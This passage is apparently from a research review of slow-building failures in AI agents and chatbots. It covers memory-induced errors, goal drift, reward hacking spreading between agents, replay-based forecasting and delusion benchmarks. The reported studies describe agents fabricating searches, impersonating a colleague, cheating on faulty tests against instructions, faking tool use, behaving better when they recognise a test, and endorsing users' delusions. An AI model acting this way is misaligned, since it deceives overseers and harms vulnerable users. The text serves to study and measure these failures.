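An accurate, current memory can still cause errors when an agent applies it to an unrelated task. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that store personal preferences and operate software. In one scenario, the agent had stored the fact that the user skims novels. When it had to merge a large product catalogue, that memory could lead it to choose a quick check of the data over a comprehensive one.

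The researchers wrote 105 such scenarios covering five traits, including impatience and thrift, and seven professional fields. In each scenario, they compared the agent's choices with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories of the trait. They then measured the share of important settings that moved to a worse value than the agent had chosen without memories. Across eight models, that share was between 38% and 83% with memories of the trait, and between 5% and 12% with neutral ones.

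These are worst cases because a language model rewrote the scenarios over several attempts to make the effect on GPT-5.2 as large as possible, and the memories often shared words with the software's settings. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove the shared words, Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85 per cent of the original effect, but GPT-5.4 showed only 41 per cent.

Many real software tools are vulnerable to such errors. An automated scan of 6,062 publicly listed tools flagged 608 as vulnerable. The researchers then tried to induce the error in 50 flagged tools and 50 others, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and three of the others. One vulnerable setting controls whether a code repository is private or public.

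Memory systems can make matters worse by storing a preference without its context. For example, a system might record a remark about holiday reading as a general preference for speed. Neither warnings in the prompt nor filters for irrelevant memories fully solved the problem.

An error caused by a saved remark may not appear until a matching task comes up. A remark saved in January could have no effect until June, when the user first asks the agent to change a setting the remark seems to apply to.

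### Drift from the original goal

Goal drift occurs when an agent gradually starts to pursue something other than the goal it was given. Suppose a warehouse tells an agent to reduce late deliveries. The agent first keeps more stock of popular items, then stops selling slow-moving ones, and finally refuses any order that might arrive late. Late deliveries fall at every step, but the business shrinks. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that drift is hard to catch in progress because it emerges from actions that each look plausible. Checking the result at the end may reveal the drift only after the agent has done most of the work.

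Recent models resist drift better than this example might suggest. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents traded simulated shares for a fictional hedge fund and were told to maximise profit. They kept to the goal well, even under pressure to abandon it. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often continued the drift.

Under iterative deployment, a company may replace an agent's model every few months but keep its memory so that the agent can continue its work. If the old model's behavior has drifted, the new model may continue that drift after reading the old records, even if it is a better model. Developers would then have to repair the stored text as well as the model.

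### Where errors enter a run

One released run of an agent in a simulated software company shows how a small error can become a long failure. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. Instead of finding Turner in the company chat, it renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else and waited. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting.

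*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this run to introduce a study of 95 other failed runs. They came from six multi-agent systems, mostly working on questions that require research. A separate instance of Claude read each run from start to finish and filled in a 38-field form covering where the first consequential error entered, whether anything in the run contradicted it and which controls could have caught it.

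Errors entered early, and in the larger of the two collections, which supplied 88 of the runs, the median error came 18 per cent of the way through a run. Forty of the 95 errors were wrong decisions by agents that had enough information, and 25 were fabrications, such as reporting a search the agent had never run. The remaining 30 included misread results and garbled handovers between agents.

In 68 of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 19, an agent explicitly acknowledged the evidence and carried on. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in some way in 34, usually by retrying or changing the plan. None of these responses fully removed the error.

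That last result follows largely from the study's design. The form recorded the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure, so an error the agents had fully repaired would not have counted. Because the sample contains no successful runs, it also can't show how often agents recover.

The researchers also judged which controls could have reached each error and which one would have acted on it most directly. The table lists the five controls that could have reached the most runs.

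| Control | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence | 70 | 11 |
| A statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Rechecking beliefs against the outside world before acting | 41 | 17 |
| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 38 | 14 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |

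Restoring a saved copy of the agent's state, a common way to recover from software faults, would have been enough in only 35 runs. In another 56, the error was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it after being restored.

These counts are judgements, because the researchers did not rerun the agents with any of the controls in place. In 88 runs, people had already marked the decisive step, and Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of it in 52 of them. The researchers checked by hand the 11 runs in which Claude placed the origin later than the marked step, but they report no wider human check of Claude's forms. Most of the runs were short, with medians of 33 and 9 steps in the two main groups, and in 92 of the 95 runs the agents changed nothing in any shared or outside system. The study is therefore useful evidence about how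 errors begin, but it contains almost nothing about errors that persist across months of work.

### Remedies and their measured effects

An agent can limit error reproduction by keeping the raw records of its work and discarding the lessons it draws from them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou built an agent that consults its records for each new task, writes guidance if past results suggest that this will help, and discards the guidance afterwards. It succeeded in 59.9 per cent of new tasks, against 49.0 per cent for agents with stored lessons, and used the fewest model calls on average. When the researchers had the agent keep its guidance, one model's success rate on household chores fell from 54.7 to 26.7 per cent, while a stronger model's fell by only 3.3 points.

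Raw records can still pass on errors, since they include whatever the agent did under bad guidance, and they go out of date. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents that only added to their memory did worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Revoking contradicted entries kept accuracy up. The tasks on which fresh guidance did well did not test how agents handle reversed facts, so an agent in a real office would probably need both fresh guidance and a way to revoke contradicted entries.

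Protecting instructions from summarising works well in tests. Chen stored the rules separately and restored them word for word after every summary, which used about 47 tokens (the word fragments that models process) each time. Violations fell to zero for all seven models. The agents also completed 99 per cent of permitted actions, compared with 90 per cent when the rule stayed in an unsummarised conversation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a model pick out users' constraints and store them separately. More than 90 per cent of the constraints survived, compared with an average of 17 per cent under ordinary summarising methods.

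Both methods protect only instructions that someone has stated. If an owner has corrected an agent's tone with one client a dozen times, the agent may have learned an unwritten rule that neither method would protect. Protected instructions can also become outdated, so someone has to review them.

Audit logs help people trace an error after they have noticed it. Shah and Kathrotia designed a harness that logs each transfer of information between the agent's context, its memory and the outside world. Each record includes a code calculated from the previous record, which exposes tampering. In 240 runs with planted faults, the records revealed the causes, as well as violations that logs of tool use alone had missed. Real failures may be harder to trace, since the testers knew which faults they had planted.

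*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a similar approach in real use. The system never deletes a record in normal operation, so its operator can trace any stored fact to the step that created it. One person ran one agent on it for 23 days, and the agent diagnosed faults in its own software in that time. Brady offers this as an illustration, and a single deployment without a comparison can't show that the logs made the agent more reliable. With such a log, the bookkeeping firm's owner could trace a bad forecast back to the first week's entry, but she would first have to realise that the forecast was wrong.

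### Steps or calendar time

How quickly developers can find these errors depends on what makes them grow. Instructions disappear as summaries accumulate, and the number of summaries depends on how much text the agent processes. An agent that summarises after every 160,000 tokens will have written 50 summaries after eight million tokens. An office assistant might need months to process that much text, but a test can run faster because it doesn't stop for nights, weekends or human replies. Lessons accumulate with the number of tasks, which testers can also run faster. To test for leaking preferences, testers can write the preferences directly into memory without running any earlier conversations.

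A fast test still needs many runs, because errors don't always grow gradually. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that in long simulations of a vending business, agents derailed suddenly in some runs and made a profit in most others. One long run without trouble would therefore be weak evidence that the next will go well.

Other errors depend on the calendar. Suppose an agent has stored 200 facts about a firm's suppliers, prices and staff, and each has a 1 per cent chance of becoming outdated in any month. After six months, the expected number of outdated facts is

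200 × (1 − 0.99^6) ≈ 12

The number of an agent's facts that go out of date in a given period is the same whether the agent completes a hundred tasks or a hundred thousand. A copy of the agent that did six months of work over a weekend would finish with almost all of its facts still correct. Testers can write changes into a simulation, as Fan and colleagues did, but only changes they have thought of. They may not think of a supplier's new invoice format or an unannounced update to the accounting software.

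By default, Brady's system halves its confidence in each stored fact every 30 days, so after 90 days a fact has an eighth of its original weight. This reduces the influence of old prices, but because every fact has the same half-life, a tax number that never changes would lose weight just as quickly.

People's habits also change over months. The firm's owner might check every forecast in January, skim them in March and stop reading them by June because none has looked wrong. An error she would have caught in the first week could then end up in a loan application. Running the agent faster would not make her habits change any sooner.

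Developers could combine simulated and real-world tests. They could first run an agent through thousands of simulated tasks, so that it has a full memory and a long history of summaries, and then place it in a few supervised offices for several months. This would let them see how changes in prices, software and staff affect an agent that has already accumulated errors from long use, without waiting for those errors to build up at the pace of office work.

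## Harms visible only across a whole population

Some harms change every user slightly. No single user's change looks unusual, so the damage is visible only in data from the whole population. A bookkeeping agent's error, by contrast, is in a file that its owner can eventually open.

### How a small shift adds up

The same arithmetic applies to loneliness and to any other trait that follows a bell curve. If serious anxiety is defined as two standard deviations above the current average, and AI use raised everyone's anxiety by 0.1 standard deviations, the share of people with serious anxiety would rise from 2.28 to 2.87 per cent. Among a billion users, about six million more people would be seriously anxious.

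On a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 10, each person's score would rise by only one point, less than the difference between a good week and a bad one. A family doctor with 1,000 patients would see about 29 serious cases instead of 23, a difference that often occurs by chance.

The total also depends on how the change is spread. If one user in ten got worse by a full standard deviation and the rest stayed the same, the average would rise by the same 0.1, but about 3.6 per cent would exceed the threshold, which is 14 million more people per billion. The two situations would look the same in a trial that reports only averages.

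Even a precise trial that detects no effect can miss a small average harm that would affect many people in a large population. Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm chatbots could not rule out a harm to emotional health of 0.05 standard deviations, which would mean nearly three million more seriously unwell people per billion users. This figure is hypothetical, since nobody has shown that AI has changed a whole population's mental health.

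### Why ordinary trials miss collective effects

A large enough trial can detect a small shift, but only if the treated people don't affect the untreated ones. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and researchers give 100 randomly chosen applicants an AI that improves their letters. Eighteen of those 100 get jobs, compared with 82 of the other 900, or about 9 per cent. AI appears to double an applicant's chances. But if all 1,000 applicants use it, there are still only 100 jobs, so the average chance is 10 per cent, as it was before AI.

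Widespread use of AI also changes prices and norms. A translator who adopts AI early can earn more per hour, but the price per page falls when every translator has it. If most people in an office use AI to answer emails within minutes, a colleague who writes replies unaided starts to look slow. Comparing users with non-users would miss any harm that affects both.

Trials can also understate an effect. The participants in Zhao and colleagues' trial gave up AI while their friends and coworkers kept using it. If whole offices had given it up together, more people would have asked one another for help, and loneliness might have fallen further.

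Once nearly everyone uses AI, no unexposed group is left. The few remaining non-users will differ from everyone else in age, income or beliefs, and they will still read AI-written text and apply to employers who screen applications with AI. If a harm takes ten years to appear, researchers might by then have nobody to compare the affected people with.

### What staggered launches can recover

Until then, researchers can use the period when some places have a product and others don't. Google put AI-written summaries above its search results for American users in May 2024, but began doing so in the European Union only in early 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared search visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German. Average monthly visits per English article fell from 4,222 to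 3,559, which is 84.3 per cent of the earlier figure. For the German articles they fell from 624 to 557, or 89.2 per cent. The method, called difference-in-differences, takes the German decline as an estimate of what would have happened to the English articles without the summaries:

0.843 / 0.892 ≈ 0.945

The summaries cut search traffic to English Wikipedia by about 5.5 per cent, or roughly 100 million visits a month. A comparison with French Wikipedia gave 4.8 per cent. Without a comparison, the researchers would have attributed a fall of almost 16 per cent to the summaries. About 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if all the lost visits were American, US search visits fell by 12 to 14 per cent.

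Other researchers have used similar gaps in access. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025), Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues studied Change.org, which gave its AI drafting tool to users in the United States, Britain and Canada before those in Australia. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with counterparts in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not readily available. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) summarises their result. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study of programmers in Italy, which temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023.

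| Source | Comparison | How long it lasted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | English Wikipedia with German and French | 8 months | Search visits about 5% lower |
| *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* | Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese counterparts | 6 months | Activity 25% lower |
| Corpus and colleagues | Three countries with Australia | 11 weeks | Petitions 49% longer and 23% more alike |
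| *Beyond Code* | Italian programmers before and after the ban | 4 days each side | No significant overall change in output |

None of these comparisons lasted a year. The petition tool comparison ended after eleven weeks, when Australians got the tool, so it would have missed any effect that takes longer to develop.

In the petition study, independent raters judged petitions written with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive. Yet petitions in the countries that had it were no more likely to attract comments or signatures, a result that a test of individual petitions would have missed. One possible explanation is that readers have limited attention, so a polished petition stands out only while most others are unpolished.

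A company can run a longer comparison by withholding a feature from a randomly chosen control group for a year or more. This would reveal slow effects on individuals, but the control group's members would still live among users and could use a rival's chatbot. To measure effects that spread between people, the company would have to withhold the feature from entire schools or towns. With forty towns, it would have only about forty independent observations, however many people lived in them, so small effects would be hard to detect.

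### Writing and ideas that grow more alike

An assistant can improve each person's writing and still make everyone's writing less varied. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, define diversity as the average dissimilarity between the work of two randomly chosen people. If a share x of people use the same AI, both members of a pair use it with probability x², neither does with probability (1 − x)², and exactly one does with probability 2x(1 − x). Therefore

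diversity = (1 − x)² H + 2x(1 − x) M + x² A

where H is the average dissimilarity between two pieces written without AI, A between two written with it, and M between one of each.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that H and M are both 0.8 and A is 0.4. The formula then simplifies to 0.8 − 0.4x². When 10 per cent of people use the AI, only 1 per cent of the eventual loss of diversity has occurred, so a researcher looking for the effect then would find almost nothing. Half of the loss comes after adoption passes 71 per cent.

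Nguyen and colleagues asked crowd workers to write short stories and scientific hypotheses with different kinds of AI help, then mixed the results to simulate different levels of adoption. Quality generally rose with adoption, while diversity fell, most steeply when the researchers assumed that people copied the AI's answer. When the AI only suggested ideas and people wrote the final text, the hypotheses were more diverse than those written without AI, and the stories were slightly less diverse. Using five models prompted with a range of personas instead of a single model also reduced the loss of diversity in most settings. These results are forecasts, since nobody in the study chose whether to adopt AI.

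Competition between AI companies may not restore much variety by itself. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had models from three companies revise 86 student essays written in 2021. The models made large changes that pushed the essays in the same direction, while the students' own revisions were small and varied in direction. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models changed the essays' meaning. The personas may therefore account for more of the gain Nguyen and colleagues found than the mix of models does.

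Abdulhai and colleagues also examined peer reviews from a leading AI conference. An earlier analysis had attributed 21 per cent of the reviews to AI. Those reviews scored papers a full point higher on average and put less weight on the clarity and significance of the research. An author who received one generous review would have no reason to suspect a general change in standards.

Other experiments also find a loss of variety. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pools six of these experiments and finds that AI help reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations. This is a large effect, but it comes from few studies. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a study outside the laboratory, in which 52,000 chess players improved with AI feedback but converged on similar opening moves.

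The evidence that whole websites have become more uniform is much weaker. Researchers usually convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and measure the embeddings' average similarity. Liu used this method to report that conservative Reddit users began to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, but withdrew the finding in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026).

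Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, trace the error to comment length. They cut the same comments to various lengths and found that similarity was higher at 150 words than at ten. The difference was eight times the reported effect. When they replaced every comment with a random one of equal length, 81 per cent of the effect remained. After correcting for length, they found no sign that ChatGPT had made Reddit's political forums or technical question-and-answer sites more uniform.

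Liu and Shu also think the Change.org study is vulnerable to this problem. Petitions there became much longer, so some of the 23 per cent rise in similarity may be due to length, and only a reanalysis could show how much. They also rechecked a randomised experiment in which some writers received AI story ideas. Those writers' stories were still more alike than the others' under all three embedding models Liu and Shu tried.

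### Public knowledge that AI draws on

AI models learn from public sites such as Wikipedia and Stack Overflow. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) points out that when someone asks a chatbot instead of using one of these sites, the community can't check the answer, and the answer isn't saved in a searchable archive.

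According to *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), new questions on Stack Overflow fell from 108,563 in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to 25,566 in December 2024. ChatGPT may not have caused all of that 76 per cent fall. The site's 25 per cent fall relative to its Russian and Chinese counterparts is a better estimate of ChatGPT's effect, but it covers only the first six months. *Good Question!* (2026) notes that programming communities on Reddit, which have stronger social ties, saw no comparable drop.

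Basic questions declined faster than advanced ones. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, classified a sample of questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about 33 per cent of the total before ChatGPT's release to 7 per cent three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 per cent. The number of advanced questions may not have risen, because the site shrank so much. Kim and colleagues found that the site's regular answerers also wrote fewer answers after the release.

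Researchers have measured the decline in public questions, but the harm to future AI models is a forecast. Old answers remain online, so the loss would show mainly when new software appears and few people discuss it in public. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) offers a more hopeful reading, that people may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis, and may use the time they save to solve harder problems in public.

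### Dependence on a few providers

Suppose a hospital buys AI assistants from two companies, each unavailable 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If half of each assistant's downtime comes from a network company that both rely on, that rises to at least 44 hours. On a normal day, the hospital would notice no difference between the two cases.

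In November 2025 an outage at the network company Cloudflare disrupted services around the world, including ChatGPT. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) cites it as background to a diary study in which knowledge workers went four days without language models and recorded the gaps this left in their work. The study describes how individuals coped, but it can't show what happens when a whole economy loses the same tool.

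Italy's ban came closer to that. Programmers' overall output did not change significantly, which suggests they depended little on ChatGPT at the time. But ChatGPT was only a few months old, and the study covered only the first four days of the ban. Claims that a long outage would now cause serious disruption are forecasts. They become more plausible if unaided skills fade, but there is too little evidence from outages so far to test them.

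### Effects between AI agents

Collective effects are easier to study in populations of AI agents, because researchers can create every member and keep some unexposed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricking the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Working alone, agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time. When they could read a shared record containing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work.

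Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Where honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 per cent. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Some of that gap may reflect the choice of problem, since none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

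Testing one agent at a time would have missed this spread, but how common it is in real use is unknown. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. The habit also spread poorly through written notes. Among fresh agents given a new problem and only an earlier agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated when the earlier agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32 per cent when it had seen an empty record.

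Agents can fail as a group without copying one another. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each of several users their own agent and had the agents share a scarce resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In all four settings tested, covering 77 scenarios, these teams produced worse results for the group than a single agent serving every user. With a shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for the single agent. Larger teams often stalled, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from four agents to sixteen.

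Paliskara and colleagues found that each setting needed its own remedy. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3. In the computing-budget setting, adding an agent to lead the team helped. These remedies require someone with authority over the whole system, and there may be no such person when strangers' agents meet in a shared workspace.

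Similar agents with the same information can also interfere with each other by making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents saw the same record and left some capacity unused. For one of the models, giving each agent a different number raised the average from 6.00 to 7.25 completed jobs out of eight.

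Researchers can reproduce these failures in a laboratory because the whole population is software and the trouble develops over a limited number of interactions. It would be harder to reproduce employers learning over several hiring seasons to distrust cover letters. Anthropic considers it plausible that interactions between agents will outnumber those involving people before anyone understands what makes them go well. That is also a forecast, but this kind of laboratory work could help people prepare for it.

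### Whether societies will adapt

Societies have adjusted to earlier technologies, and fears about them often proved wrong. News publishers worried that sites such as Google News would take their readers, but Google News was sending them readers. When it became unavailable in Spain, visits to Spanish publishers fell, according to research that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan review.

Their result for AI summaries was in the opposite direction. A list of headlines gives people a reason to click, whereas a summary may already answer their question, so the earlier case offers limited reassurance about AI summaries.

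Stack Overflow has begun to adapt. It now handles a larger share of hard questions, and in 2024 it agreed to supply its knowledge to OpenAI. Its owners could react because they could see their traffic fall.

When a harm is spread thinly, nobody is well placed to notice it. If AI caused six million additional cases of serious anxiety among a billion users, no user would have a particular reason to blame AI, and no company's accounts would show the loss. The gradual loss of human influence over institutions, which some researchers fear, would be hard to notice for the same reason. History gives us reason to be confident that people will respond to losses they can see, but to see a small shift in a whole population, they need measurements from before most of it was exposed.

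## Replayed conversations, simulated users and accelerated tests

Measuring people before and after they are exposed to a product takes as long as the exposure does. Hardware makers have the same problem and a partial solution. A company can't run a new chip for ten years before selling it, so its engineers run samples hot and count how many fail. Many chip failures come from slow physical or chemical changes, and heat speeds these up by an amount that engineers can calculate with a formula named after the chemist Svante Arrhenius:

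acceleration factor = e^[(E / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

E is the activation energy, the barrier that the process has to overcome. Boltzmann's constant, k, is 8.617 × 10^−5 electronvolts (eV) per kelvin, and the temperatures are in kelvin. Suppose E is 0.7 eV, a common assumption for chips, and that the chip runs at 55°C (328.15 K) in normal use and at 125°C (398.15 K) in the test. Then

E / k = 0.7 / (8.617 × 10^−5) ≈ 8,123

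1/328.15 − 1/398.15 ≈ 0.000536

e^(8,123 × 0.000536) ≈ e^4.35 ≈ 78

The chip ages about 78 times faster in the test than in normal use, so 1,000 hours of testing, or about six weeks, simulates nearly nine years of use.

The calculation holds only if heat speeds up the same process that would cause the failure in normal use. Suppose the chip also has a weak solder joint that fails by a process with an activation energy of 0.3 eV. The acceleration factor for that process is about 6.5, so the six-week test covers only about nine months of normal use, and chips that passed could start failing within a year. Engineers could also reject a sound chip because the test melted a plastic part that would never melt in normal use.

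### What could play the part of heat for a person

One way to shorten a test is to have volunteers use the AI for more hours a day. Twenty minutes a day for six months comes to about 61 hours, which a volunteer could complete in eight days at eight hours a day. But this works only if the harm depends on total hours. Friends may stop calling someone they haven't heard from in six months, but they will hardly notice eight days of silence. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who had held an account longer benefited more from giving up AI, but the benefit didn't depend on their daily minutes of use. This is weak evidence that more hours a day can't simply replace months of use.

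Researchers could also try to speed up a test with a stronger dose, such as a chatbot that is warmer or more flattering than any company would sell. But the stronger dose may set off a different process from the one in ordinary use. The volunteers in Kirk and colleagues' trial were most drawn to a moderately warm chatbot and disliked the warmest one, and in Chandra and colleagues' simulations very frequent flattery was easier to spot. An extreme chatbot could put people off within a day, and researchers would learn little about a mild one that people keep using for a year.

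Even with a good candidate, researchers would have to measure the acceleration factor. Engineers estimate the activation energy by running chips at several temperatures until they fail. Doing the same with people would be unethical, because it would mean giving groups different doses until some came to harm. It would also be slow, because researchers would have to wait for the harm to appear at the ordinary dose at least once to check the calculation.

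The quick tests now in use therefore replace the person with a recording, a script or another language model, rather than speeding the person up.

### Replaying recorded conversations

OpenAI calls its form of conversation replay Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and remove everything after it.
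2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit that searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has described before.
4. Have another language model check each reply for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies showing each kind is the forecast.
5. After release, measure real replies in the same way and compare them with the forecast.

The researchers tested replay on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They compared it with OpenAI's older method, which tests models on difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They looked at nine kinds of forbidden content, such as harassment, across three changes of model, which gave 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of the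 13 (92 per cent), and the older method in seven (54 per cent). Across all 27 cases, replay was right in 20 and the older method in 16.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers also tried assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model, and this predicted rates better than the older method did. Replay was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds, but no better on average. Its advantage was clearer among the kinds whose rates changed a lot, where it was more accurate for eight of 11. However, a developer can't know in advance which rates those will be.

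OpenAI reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute the error to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the replay had faithfully reproduced the product.

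Two of the 20 categories resemble the slow harms described in earlier sections. For replies that encourage an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, replay forecast a rate of 10.6 per 100,000, slightly below the previous model's 12.6, but the actual rate was 32.1. For replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, the forecast was 3.1 and the actual rate was 5.2. Better replay software might correct both errors, but even a perfect forecast would count replies rather than people, so it would not show whether 32 bad replies went to 32 users who were unaffected or to one user who read them every night.

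Replay has an advantage over invented tests because its sample comes from real traffic, which includes messages from people who have used ChatGPT for a year, with whatever habits they have formed. Models also have trouble telling a replay from real use, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations, it classed 5.1 per cent of replays and 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9 per cent of conventional tests.

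But the people in the recordings were responding to the old model. Suppose the woman from the first section told the old model about a quarrel at work, it suggested that she have lunch with the colleague, and her next recorded message says the lunch went well. A new model might have told her that the colleague couldn't be trusted, but in the replay it still receives the message about the lunch. The researchers can judge its next reply, but not whether months of talking to it would have left her lonely.

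Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method is a single-turn approximation that may miss how user and model adapt to each other. When they simulated several turns, their estimates did not meaningfully improve. That is little reassurance about slow harm, because the experiments were preliminary and the estimates concerned how often replies break rules across all of ChatGPT's traffic. Simulating more turns could leave that average unchanged and still change the results a great deal for the few users whose conversations are going wrong.

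Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) instead used the public WildChat collection to forecast rates of misbehaviour, although its conversations date from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times larger. WildChat is also poorly suited to finding failures that build up over many messages, because about 67 per cent of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages.

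### Replaying conversations that went wrong

*DelusionEval* replays the conversations in which slow harm is most likely to show. It uses the logs of 18 people who had been through delusional spirals, from the collection that Moore and colleagues analysed. The test set contains 589 stretches of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot had clearly shown at least one of 16 behaviours, most of them harmful. For each user message in a stretch, the model under test receives the real conversation up to that point and writes a reply, which another model scores. The next test uses the real transcript again, without the tested model's reply.

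The table gives the results for two of the behaviours.

| Model | Replies endorsing a delusion | Replies discouraging self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 28.0% |

Newer models were not always safer. GPT-4o came out after GPT-4 Turbo and endorsed delusions twice as often. A model could also do well on one behaviour and badly on another. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, rarely endorsed delusions but also hardly ever discouraged self-harm.

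Every model endorsed fewer delusions than the original chatbots had, but this comparison overstates the improvement. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet when the researchers ran it again on the same conversations, its rate of endorsing delusions fell from 85.4 to 36.7 per cent. Much of that drop was to be expected, because the researchers had picked stretches where the chatbot misbehaved, and rerunning the same model on such stretches will usually give better results.

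The rest may come from parts of the real product that the test lacked, such as hidden instructions and persistent memory. If so, the test understates the danger. Most tests have this weakness because researchers usually send messages straight to the model rather than through the app that people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) is one of the few audits to compare the two routes, in conversations of 20 turns.

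The researchers also varied how much of the earlier conversation the model was given. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 per cent of its replies to suicidal users when given only the chosen stretch, and in 41.1 per cent when also given 350 earlier messages. Each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the rate of replies expressing attachment to the user by about 6, even after the researchers allowed for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour.

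Testing only short conversations would have made GPT-5.4 look safer than it is. The size of the effect is less certain, because the self-harm conversations came from only six people. Part of the rise may also reflect how long conversations differ from short ones, since only long ones can supply 350 earlier messages.

Adding old messages takes seconds, so this is one slow effect that a laboratory can reproduce quickly. The test reproduces only how a long history changes the chatbot's replies, because the user's messages are already recorded.

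### Scripts that get worse by degrees

Real chat logs are scarce and private, so many researchers write their own conversations. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) built a test from 16 scripts of 12 messages each. Each script has four phases of three messages, in which the user begins with ordinary loneliness or curiosity, starts to see hidden connections, becomes convinced of them and finally plans to act on them. The researchers based these phases on reported cases, some of which took months. In half the scripts the user states the delusion and the plan openly, and in the other half the user only hints at them.

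They ran the scripts on eight models and scored each reply 0 if it challenged the delusion, 1 if it let it pass and 2 if it endorsed it. The average was 0.91. The models did worse with the scripts that only hinted. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested that the user seek help. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with an average of 0.26, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, with 1.34.

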